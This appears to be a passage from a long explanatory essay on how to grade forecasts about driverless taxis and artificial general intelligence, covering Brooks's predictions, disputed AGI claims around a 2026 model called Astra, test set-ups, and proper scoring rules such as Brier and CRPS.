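Most people would call a car that arrives with an empty driver's seat and takes them across the city a driverless taxi. On that reading, the forecast failed. The main argument for this reading is that giving advice isn't driving. A human driver who radios a dispatcher about a closed road is still the driver, and Interiano makes the same comparison for Aurora's trucks. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, likens Waymo's agents to air traffic controllers, who guide aircraft without flying them. Brooks's 2019 comment excluded cars operated by a person, and if Waymo's account is accurate, nobody operates its cars. This reading also matches what most people wanted to know. Someone who bought a taxi business in 2018, expecting no driverless competition in San Francisco before 2032, would have lost money regardless of how the cars handled dark traffic lights.

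Brooks can reply that he was forecasting the car companies had promised, one that needs no human help. Companies expected rides to be cheap because they would no longer pay people to help with the driving, and each remote agent reduces that saving. The comparison with a dispatcher is also limited, because a taxi driver whose radio fails keeps driving, whereas Waymo's cars blocked junctions when the agents couldn't keep up. If the forecast concerned cars that need no such help, it hasn't failed, but it can't be confirmed until the end of 2031. It would fail if Waymo ran the service without remote help in 2029.

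A grader could also call the forecast partly wrong. Brooks correctly predicted that cars wouldn't soon handle every situation alone, but he wrongly assumed that a taxi service would have to wait until they could. This ruling explains his mistake better than the other two because it shows he overlooked that a few dozen people could help thousands of cars through difficult moments. But Brooks made one forecast about a service, so a grader who splits it after seeing the outcome credits him with a claim he never made separately. The grader would also have to say which part was wrong, since almost any forecast could be called partly wrong.

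The evidence from before 2022 favours judging the forecast as failed, because Brooks had excluded remote drivers but hadn't clearly excluded remote advisers. It isn't conclusive, since other people at the time described self-driving cars as needing no human intervention at all. A record of how often Waymo's agents change what a car does would help, but only if Brooks also said how rare those changes must be before he would call the car driverless.

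### How Brooks graded himself

In January 2025, Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this, where an event appears to have happened much earlier than he predicted, although companies haven't delivered the technology they promised. His other example is flying cars. In 2018 the term meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly, but it now means an electric helicopter that can't drive.

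The category is useful because it makes the dispute visible, whereas Brooks could have simply marked the forecast correct. But by definition it protects only forecasts that something would take a long time, and he introduced it when one of those forecasts was at risk of failing. It may also have closed a question that is still open. In July 2026, Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counted nine remaining forecasts about cars, six of them with dates from 2031 to 2045. That count is right only if it leaves out the taxi forecast for 2032, so he seems to regard that forecast as settled, although it could still fail under his own strict meaning.

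In the same post, he relaxed the meaning of "driverless" for another forecast, that driverless taxi services wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He had meant "really driverless", he wrote, but would now count services like Waymo's "since the world has changed out from under me". This was a concession to his critics, because it made the forecast easier to refute, but he risked little because he was confident that it would come true anyway. The table applies both meanings to his three main forecasts about taxis.

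| Forecast | No remote help allowed | Remote advice allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Not in 10 major US cities before 2025 | Correct | Correct: Waymo served three at the end of 2024 |
| Not in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Open, very likely to hold | Open, likely to hold |
| No service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Open | Failed |

The choice of meaning changes the result only for the 2032 forecast, the one where Brooks kept the strict meaning. He may have been sincere, since he had objected to remote drivers from the start. But a grader with no stake in the outcome would have applied the same meaning to all three forecasts.

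Readers noticed the problem earlier, in a Hacker News discussion titled *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025). One commenter called Brooks "too self-congratulatory" about Waymo and said his standard was so ambiguous that probably nothing the company did would meet it. The commenter expected that even if a person stepped in only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could multiply that rate by all the miles Americans drive and call the total too high. Another suggested putting the forecasts on an outside platform such as Metaculus. Someone else would then make the final decision, but they would still have to interpret "driverless" unless Brooks had defined it when he submitted the question.

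Brooks defends his grading by saying that people may be happy with Waymo, but the company hasn't delivered what the industry promised. The cars still need support from customer agents, staff who send commands, and gig workers who do jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. He was forecasting the promised technology, so he wants credit for saying it would take longer. This is a good reply to anyone who says the industry was right, but a weaker defence of the 2032 forecast, whose wording describes a service and compares it with Uber. Shutting a door isn't driving, so only the staff who send commands affect whether the service counts as "driverless". Brooks also hasn't answered the commenter's main point, because he still hasn't said how much help would be acceptable.

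### Calling a forecast before its date

In July 2026, Brooks ruled on seven forecasts before they were due, marking each with one or two asterisks. Three of them, including the 50-city forecast, had dates of 2028. On the other two, he ruled that before then no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that no deployed robot would carry parcels from a van into a house. At least one of the seven rulings went against him, on his forecast that paid suborbital flights would run more than once a week by 2026.

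Judging a forecast before its deadline is reasonable when the outcome is still far from the threshold. Brooks predicted that electric cars wouldn't make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, and nothing in the first half of 2026 suggested it was about to triple. His early rulings on the two robot forecasts depend more on his judgment, because he inferred from the lack of convincing demonstrations that no product could be ready in eighteen months.

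The 50-city forecast had less room for error than he thought. Waymo served five cities at the end of 2025, and he expected it to serve ten by the end of 2026. It would then have had to quintuple that number in 2027 to reach 50. By early November 2026 it served 15, having added ten in ten months. To reach 50 before 2028, it would need to add 35 more in about fourteen months. At its previous pace, it would serve about 29 cities by the end of 2027. If it tripled the number again, it would serve about 45.

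The counting rule could narrow the gap further. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*, counts 13 operating areas, not 15 cities. But one operating area can contain several of the 100 biggest cities. Waymo's San Francisco area reaches San Jose, and Chandler was the 84th largest US city when Waymo began there. A grader who counts each of these cities will get a higher total than one who counts operating areas. The forecast will probably still hold, especially after the freeway ban, but the reasoning Brooks gave for it was out of date within four months.

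An early ruling on a no-earlier-than forecast is itself a forecast that nothing will change before the deadline. The grader should give it a probability and check the original forecast again when the date arrives. Brooks gives no probabilities, but he promises to mention each forecast when its date comes up.

### The industry's predictions

Brooks compares his record with a slide of twenty predictions about driverless cars, mostly by car and technology executives, taken from a web page as it stood in March 2017. In January 2026, he reported that eighteen had come due and that none had happened, even late. Forecasts that something will happen no earlier than a given date look good at first, because in the early years the event usually hasn't happened yet. The executives had predicted that things would happen by a given date, and a forecast of that kind fails as soon as the date passes without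 the event.

The web page was probably Driverless Future, which collected such statements and named the press reports they came from. Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* also explains what several companies meant by "autonomous". Five of the statements are checked in the table.

| Company | What it said | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaguar Land Rover | Fully autonomous driving "within the next 10 years" (said in 2014) | 2024 | Wrong |
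| Daimler | Cars that drive without human intervention "could be available" | 2025 | No such cars on sale, but it only called them possible |
| Ford | A high-volume level 4 vehicle in commercial operation | 2021 | Wrong |
| Nissan | Cars that handle city junctions and heavy traffic without the driver stepping in | 2020 | Wrong |
| Toyota | Cars that enter and leave highways and change lanes without driver input | 2020 | Depends on whether a driver may supervise |

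Ford's failure is the easiest to establish, because the company named a level of automation and a year, and its chief executive, Jim Hackett, later admitted the mistake. "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles," he said, according to Autocar Professional's *Hands-off driving is not allowed in Europe despite tech existing*. Waymo's success doesn't fulfil Ford's prediction, since Ford was talking about its own cars. Daimler said only "could", so its forecast doesn't count as a clear miss. Toyota's statement was much more modest than the others, and listing only the company and the year makes it look bolder than it was.

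Brooks was right in general that the companies were far too optimistic, and most of them missed by so much that the meaning of "driverless" doesn't matter. It does matter for Google, which eventually built the service. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* reports that Google claimed in 2015 that it would have a final self-driving product in five years. A checker comparing this prediction with Brooks's has to apply the same meaning to both. If remote advice is allowed and the San Francisco rides of 2022 count as that product, Google's date was about two years too early and Brooks's earliest date was ten years too late. If the cars must need no remote help, Google's prediction failed and Brooks's is still open.

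### Reporting both results

When a term has changed meaning, a checker should report the result under the old meaning and the new one. For this forecast, the entry could read:

The forecast failed if "driverless" allows remote advice, as it usually does now. Waymo began such rides in San Francisco in 2022, ten years before Brooks's earliest date, although Brooks dates their start to 2024. If "driverless" rules out all human help with the driving, as Brooks says it did in 2018, the forecast is open until the end of 2031.

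If the entry used only the new meaning, companies could fulfil old promises by redefining them. It should still include the new meaning alongside the old one, so that readers learn that people were taking half a million of these rides a week. It should also cite the evidence for the old meaning, preferably from before the event.

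## Artificial general intelligence: judging an arrival with no agreed test

The dispute over Brooks's taxi forecast was about one word, but with AGI, people disagree about whether and when it arrived. By September 2026, among well-informed people who had seen the same machines, some thought AGI had arrived three years earlier, some thought it had arrived that week, and others thought it was still a long way off.

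### Claims that AGI has arrived

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford wrote that large language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has given different answers about whether AGI has arrived. Interviewed in December 2025 for *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win* (Kantrowitz, 2025), he proposed that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world much, Windows Central reports. In a Forbes profile in February 2026, he said that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares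 AGI*. Satya Nadella, who runs OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said in the Forbes profile that he didn't think anyone was close to AGI, according to a summary titled *Latest Analysis*.

In March 2026, Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, how many years away AGI was. Fridman defined it as an AI system able to start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. "I think we've achieved AGI." The company did not have to last, he explained, because Fridman "didn't say forever". An AI agent might make an app that a few billion people used for 50 cents, he said, and the business might close soon afterwards. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

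Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars, but revenue isn't the same as what a company is worth, and most people wouldn't call a business that folds within months successful. Huang also changed from saying that AI had achieved this to saying that it was possible, and he named no company that an AI had built. Fortune (2026) calls the test very unusual, but it is easier to check than most AGI claims because a billion-dollar company run by software would be easy to notice.

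On 6 September 2026 Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time crediting OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he also promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Huang didn't define AGI or mention the test from March, by which it had supposedly existed for six months. Between March and September, according to TechSpot, he had told investors that the milestone was senseless.

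Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hedged more when the company launched Astra on 3 September. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls that OpenAI had once expected a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI". He says things hadn't "played out like that at all", but he thinks the AGI era has begun. He expects the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about opinion, so a survey could check it if someone fixed the question and date.

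At the press briefing for the launch, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes him predicting that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

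A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) attributed a firmer statement to Brockman: "For me personally, I do think we're there." It links to the Stratechery interview, but the sentence isn't in the transcript. Brockman may have said it somewhere else. A grader who trusted the quotation would still record the interview as a plain claim that AGI had arrived, although Brockman spread the date over three models in it.

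Within hours, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* reports. Two researchers who promoted the idea of AGI long before companies took it up were also unconvinced by current systems. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the whole internet. Ben Goertzel, who had been using Astra, found that it lacked a creative spark and said it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster. The second complaint seems odd, since AGI is supposed to match people.

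### Why definitions fail as markers

In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why these arguments don't end. They compare AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's scientists could be certain when they had succeeded, because a bomb explodes, and its effect on the world was immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be less obvious and less sudden than the bomb, though many people expect it to be equally so.

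They sort definitions of AGI into those based on a system's effects on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in tests. The table lists four of the well-known definitions that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner collected, with the evidence a grader would need for each.

| Definition of AGI | Evidence a grader would need |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Comparisons with people across most kinds of paid work |
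| Pennachin and Goertzel: software that solves varied problems and controls itself, with its own thoughts, worries and feelings | A way to detect thoughts and feelings in software |
| Google DeepMind: AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | An agreed list of tasks, and a choice of which people to compare |
| François Chollet: a system that can efficiently learn new skills outside its training data | Unfamiliar tasks, and knowledge of what was in the training data |

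Definitions based on a system's effects on the world, such as OpenAI's, get closest to what people care about. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can test for such effects by examining the system in a laboratory. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients, and they think society shouldn't. The effects also come too late to mark AGI's arrival, since companies have to adopt a technology before anyone can see how it changes their work.

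The work itself also changes, because when machines take over a task, its price tends to fall and people move to other tasks. Suppose an AI system outperforms people at 60% of paid work, measured by value, and the price of that work then drops by nine tenths. If customers buy the same amount as before, the automated work is now worth 6 for every 40 of everything else, or about 13% of the total. The system met OpenAI's definition when it came out but no longer does, because automation lowered the price of the work it does.

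Definitions based on inner workings require a machine to understand, reason or plan as people do. Researchers can't observe these processes directly, so they infer them from behaviour, but engineers keep finding ways to produce the same behaviour without them. A language model that plays chess badly can still beat any human by downloading a chess program. People would disagree about whether this is cheating or an intelligent choice of tool.

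Tests are by far the most common way to define AGI, and Metaculus's questions about AGI use them. A test gives a clear result, but companies may aim for it, and a system built to pass it may be of little use for anything else.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can judge only in retrospect whether a system was AGI. They also explain why "we'll know it when we see it" hasn't worked. People who try a new model imagine it doing the work they know best, and the gap between a clever demonstration and a useful product varies enormously between kinds of work. As an example, they noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful agent for booking travel. Hindustan Times mentions a demonstration of Astra booking a tennis court. On the day of the launch, Siegler complained that his computer still couldn't get his mother home from the airport.

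Their argument is convincing against a company that declares AGI on the day it releases a model, but it is weaker as advice on how to find the date later. Suppose that by 2045 AI does most office work. A historian could date AGI to ChatGPT in 2022, which Toner considers "general" in a meaningful way, to Astra in 2026, or to some system of the 2030s that made the difference in practice. The historian would know the effects but would still need a definition to choose among these dates. Hindsight would probably also make the chosen date look more obvious than it was. Brockman's remark about looking back already suggests a reply to their argument.

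### Narrower thresholds that could matter at once

Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single thing from a distance. In the early 2000s, when AI was still far from it, the term was useful for distinguishing general systems from programs that only read postcodes or detected card fraud. The best current systems are inside the cloud. They meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others, so the term no longer refers to anything definite. Someone can accept this and still believe that AI will cross an important threshold. Toner recommends that people who expect a sudden change name the specific development that would cause it.

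One of her examples is fully automated AI research. If AI systems could do everything involved in designing better AI systems, progress might speed up very quickly, because each generation would build a more capable successor. Her other examples are AI as adaptable as people, AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and AI that deserves moral consideration.

Automated research is the most serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, because it avoids both of their main objections. It wouldn't depend on adoption by ordinary businesses, since the AI company would use it itself. It is also easier to observe than general intelligence. A company could have AI run one project without human researchers for three months, then compare the results with those of a similar project staffed by people.

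Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, that it might have some sudden effects, and that the world needs early warning of it. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't include self-improvement, because a system could match people at most tasks without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. They and Toner largely agree on this point.

People who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who doubt it disagree about how much full automation would speed up research. Besides human work, AI research needs computing power, data from the real world, and good ideas that researchers may all be ignoring. Suppose a project takes people four weeks of thinking and writing code and six weeks of waiting for experiments to run. An AI that did the human part instantly would cut the project from ten weeks to six, making research about 1.7 times as fast,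 which would be a meaningful gain but not an explosion. The gain would be larger if the AI also chose better experiments and needed fewer of them. A forecaster therefore needs separate criteria for automating research and for accelerating it, because the first could happen years before the second.

Outsiders would also have to rely on what the company tells them. At the Astra briefing, according to Siegler, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said that earlier models had played a significant role in supervising Astra's training. That could mean anything from routine monitoring to most of the work. A company might exaggerate such a role to attract investors, or play it down for fear of regulators.

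### One model, two scores

The most quoted evidence about Astra comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI agent into small game-like environments it has never seen, where it must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error, without instructions. People solve essentially all of these environments, and Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains why Astra's score differed between two test set-ups. In the standard set-up, the testing software removes the model's reasoning after every move so that ARC Prize can compare models from different companies on equal terms. Astra scored 62.7% this way. The same model scored 99.9% in the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, where it kept its reasoning from one move to the next. In that run,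 it also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

The standard score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals because other developers can't use OpenAI's adapter, according to Live Science. The adapter score is more useful for comparing Astra with people, who remember what they tried a moment ago. If people lost their memory between moves, they would also score lower, but that wouldn't show they were less intelligent.

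A forecast made in spring 2026 might have predicted that an AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. Astra reached that threshold in September with the adapter, but fell 27 points short in the standard set-up. The forecast would probably have looked complete to readers at the time because it included a test, a score and a deadline, but it didn't specify which set-up counted.

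Even the higher score doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize says that solving its test isn't proof, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. Astra's results are less impressive on tests that resemble office work, which are closer to OpenAI's definition. It completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks called Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows of many steps. If "most" means more than half, the first two scores are high enough and the third is too low. But none of these scores measures whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, because completing 59% of the tasks in a test is different from outperforming people at 59% of paid work.

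### When did a machine pass the Turing test?

The Turing test is an older example of a threshold that machines probably crossed without anyone agreeing on a date. Brockman told Stratechery that he admired Alan Turing's 1950 paper because Turing avoided defining intelligence and instead proposed something people could observe.

Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People later turned this forecast into a pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that a machine had passed. Many AI researchers objected that the judges had excused strange answers because they thought they were talking to a child with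 imperfect English.

In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran a harder version. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program simultaneously for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they found it more convincing than the actual people. Without those instructions, the figure was only 36%. As with Astra, the same model passed or failed depending on the set-up.

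The study also suggests that 30% is a poor pass mark. Judges chose ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so a program could come fairly close to 30% with almost no ability.

A checker can defend 2014 as the date a machine passed Turing's test if fooling 30% of judges is enough, or 2025 if the machine has to do at least as well as a real person in a short chat. If the judges must be experts who question the machine for hours, there may be no date yet, because few people have run such a test. Turing's forecast was for 2000, so the machine passed fourteen years late by the first standard and twenty-five years late by the second. Neither date became generally accepted, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand which test would count. Most people had also lost interest in the answer by the time a machine did well in a careful study. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman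 that AI had "surpassed that point a long time ago" but didn't say when.

### Demoting a feat once a machine manages it

People lost interest in the Turing test partly because they stopped believing that it measured intelligence. Musser describes this as a habit. When programs beat people at chess and then Go, and when chatbots appeared, the field redrew the line between human and machine to put the new feat on the machine's side. He thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the line instead.

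It can be reasonable to drop a test for general intelligence after a machine passes it. Before 1997, someone might have believed that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue won, that person had to conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that chess didn't require general intelligence. The second conclusion was clearly right, because Deep Blue couldn't hold a conversation or plan a journey.

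Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything, so he says that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He thinks many people who now say "AGI" mean superhuman intelligence or consciousness. A 2015 forecast that AGI would arrive by 2025 was right on his definition, but probably wrong if AGI has to match people at most of their work. The forecaster may never have thought about the difference.

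A grader can tell a reasonable demotion from an evasive one by checking what the critic said beforehand. Forrester, a business consultancy, accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped develop one definition of AGI and then answered Huang by pointing to a harder list of ten tasks. But Marcus published that list at the end of 2024, before the definition came out in October 2025. He may have picked the stricter standard because it suited him, but he didn't invent it after seeing Astra. A grader should also check companies' claims against what they said earlier. OpenAI's charter definition is years old, and Brockman called Astra the start of the AGI era without showing that it met that definition.

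### Ways of forcing an answer

Some people need a decision on whether artificial general intelligence has arrived, even though the term has no settled meaning. They have tried letting one party to a contract decide, having experts vote, staging a contest, or using a list of tasks.

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force. Microsoft's rights covered only technology developed before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached it, so OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration at Microsoft's expense. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. The following February, Altman and Nadella gave opposite answers in the same magazine profile about whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the panel might have found it hard to decide.

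When reporters at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler. If a contract uses a calendar date instead, both companies know in advance when their rights will end and don't have to argue about whether AGI has arrived. But such a contract produces no ruling on AGI that a forecaster could use. Brockman's announcement also had far fewer consequences than it would have had under the old agreement, and Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

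The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters about AI, uses a vote. It asks when most members of its panel will agree that AGI exists. A vote can always produce an answer, and the panel can consider evidence that nobody foresaw when the question was written, such as a test that turns out to be easy to game. A vote also prevents someone with a clear stake in the answer, such as Huang, from settling the matter alone.

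The weakness of a vote is that it measures when people become convinced that AGI has arrived. In December 2025, Altman described a "fuzzy period" in which some people think AGI exists and their number is growing. If opinion spreads gradually in this way, as innovations do, the date depends on the share of votes required. For example, if 30% of a panel agreed in 2026 and 70% in 2034, with steady growth in between, a simple majority would give a date of 2030 and a two-thirds rule would give 2033. Replacing a few members could also move the date, and members who have publicly predicted a late arrival may be slow to admit an early one. A written definition reduces this problem, although the panel still has to judge whether a system meets it.

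In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their version of the test is far stricter than a five-minute chat. Three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. Because both men agreed to these rules long before either could know who would benefit from them, the result is harder to dispute than one from a test that a company picked after seeing its own scores.

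Kapor and Kurzweil had to decide in 2002 what would be worth knowing in 2029. A win for Kurzweil would now be better evidence of how well a model can imitate a person than of how capable it is. And if nobody staged the contest, Kapor's statement that no machine had passed would be literally true, whatever machines could do by then.

Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, bet on a list of ten tasks, with a deadline at the end of 2027. AGI Society reports that they would count success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system is general. A list tests a wider range of abilities than a single contest, and allowing two failures keeps one badly chosen task from deciding the outcome. Checkers can also track progress before the deadline by recording which tasks AI systems have completed.

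Some tasks on the bet's list are ordinary professional work, such as writing a legal brief without inventing any cases. But three require AI to produce books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays good enough for an Oscar, and scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel. A system has to complete eight of the ten tasks, so it needs at least one of these three. Hardly any human could do that, which supports Forrester's complaint that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. Judging whether work deserves a prize is also partly a matter of taste. Two fair judges could disagree about the same novel, so the bet may have to be settled by a vote after all.

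Any list also has to specify whether a single system must complete all the tasks. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Crediting Astra with the proof would therefore make it look more general than anyone has shown it to be. If the list allows any combination of AI systems, a grader could reasonably count the proof once independent mathematicians have confirmed it.

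## Scoring forecasts when the arrival date is uncertain

A grader who can't decide whether AGI arrived in 2022, in 2026 or not at all can still calculate a forecaster's score under each answer. Changing the answer can have little effect on the scores or reverse the ranking of two forecasters. The scoring formulas come mostly from weather forecasting and medical statistics, where people check thousands of forecasts.

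### Yes-or-no forecasts

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give weather forecasters no reason for "playing the system", that is, for announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

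score = (p − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Brier's original formula added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its scores are twice as large as those from the modern formula.

The squaring matters because without it, forecasters could raise their average score by exaggerating. Suppose a grader awarded points equal to the probability a forecaster had given to whatever happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this rule to the question of whether a die will land on six, which has a true chance of about 17%. A forecaster who says 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while one who says 5% earns 0.80.

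Lower Brier scores are better, and exaggerating a probability raises the score on average. If the real chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the randomness of the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

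That holds only if the grader's ruling matches the event the forecaster had in mind. Suppose someone gave a 70% chance that household robots would be common by 2030, and graders disagree about whether they are. The forecast scores 0.09 if they rule that it happened and 0.49 if they rule that it didn't. If the first ruling has a 60% chance, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.09 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.25. Someone who knows nothing about robots and always says 50% also scores 0.25.

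The two forecasters tie because 70% and 50% are equally far from 60%, the chance that the graders rule favourably. A forecast of 60% would have been best, with an expected score of 0.24. A forecaster who wants a good score therefore has to predict how the graders will rule as well as what robots will do.

Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. This makes the score very sensitive to wrong rulings. Suppose graders get 5% of their rulings wrong, roughly the error rate that FutureSearch estimated for its automated resolver. A forecaster who knew every answer would lose an average of 0.35 per question by always giving it 99.9%,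 compared with 0.20 by giving it 95%. The Brier scores would be nearly equal, at 0.050 and 0.048.

Weather researchers have a similar problem with faulty instruments. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) separates the true outcome from the recorded one and warns that errors in the record can make scores misleading. For AI forecasts, the recorded outcome is the graders' ruling, so a mistaken ruling can have the same effect.

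### Forecasts of a date

A forecaster who is asked when something will arrive can give a probability for every possible deadline, for example 10% by 2026 and 50% by 2030. The usual score for such a forecast is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to arrival by time t, and T is the actual arrival date. The term 1[t ≥ T] is 0 before arrival and 1 from then on. At each date, the squared part is the Brier score for the question "Has it arrived yet?", and the integral adds these scores over all dates. The score is in years, and lower is better. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) points out that the CRPS is proper too.

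Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2025 spreads the probability evenly over the next ten years, so that F rises by 10 percentage points a year. If the grader rules that the arrival came at the start of 2027, the first two years add only 0.03 to the score, because F was still low. The remaining eight years add 1.71, because F was only 20% at the start of 2027 and took until 2035 to reach 100%. The total is 1.73 years. If the grader instead rules that the arrival came at the start of 2030, the five years before it and the five years after it each add about 0.42, for a total of 0.83 years.

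A second forecaster gives a single year, 2027. F then jumps from 0 to 1 at the start of that year, and the score is the number of years between the forecast and the arrival, so it is 0 if the ruling is 2027 and 3 if the ruling is 2030.

The winner therefore depends on the ruling about when the technology arrived. The bold forecaster would win if the arrival came before early March 2028, the cautious one would win if it came later, and they would tie at that point. Rulings on a technology that spreads gradually can easily differ by three years, since it can take longer than that to get from a 10% threshold to a 50% one. If a grader gave the 2027 ruling a 60% chance and the 2030 ruling 40%, the bold forecaster would have the better expected score, 1.2 years against 1.37.

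### When nobody recorded the exact date

Graders may agree on the threshold and still not know when adoption crossed it. Suppose a survey finds robots in fewer than 10% of homes at the start of 2027, and the next survey finds them in more than 10% at the start of 2030. Adoption crossed 10% sometime between the two. The simplest solution is to score each forecast against every date in that interval, which gives a range of 0.83 to 1.73 years for the cautious forecaster and 0 to 3 years for the bold one.

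*Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) gives each forecast a single score even when the date of the event is uncertain. The paper predicts when hospital patients will die. For patients still alive, the date of death was known only to fall between their last visit and an assumed maximum age of 120. The scoring formula leaves this interval out of the integral, so it penalises a forecast only for probability placed before the interval starts or after it ends. For the robot surveys, the formula gives the cautious forecaster a penalty of 0.44 and the bold one a penalty of 0.

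Applying this formula to regular surveys creates a loophole. Suppose the surveys take place at the start of 2025, 2030 and 2035. A forecaster who puts all the probability on the first day of 2030 scores a perfect 0 whether the arrival falls between the first two surveys or the last two, because the formula leaves out whichever interval contains the event.

A grader can close the loophole by choosing the dates to be scored in advance and treating each survey as a separate yes-or-no question. With surveys at the start of 2027, 2030 and 2033, the cautious forecast amounts to a 20%, 50% and 80% chance that the threshold has been reached by each date. If it is reached between the first two surveys, the Brier scores are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.04, an average of 0.11. The grader could also use the logarithmic score on the 30% chance the forecaster gave that interval. Neither method distinguishes between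 forecasters who disagree only about the date within the interval, which is fair because the surveys don't show when in the interval the threshold was reached.

When the arrival date is unknown but one of the possible dates is correct, it makes sense to average a forecast's score over those dates, provided the grader has some idea how likely each is. When people disagree about the date because they interpret the forecast differently, the average doesn't correspond to any of their interpretations, so the grader should report a separate score for each.

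### Forecasts that are still open

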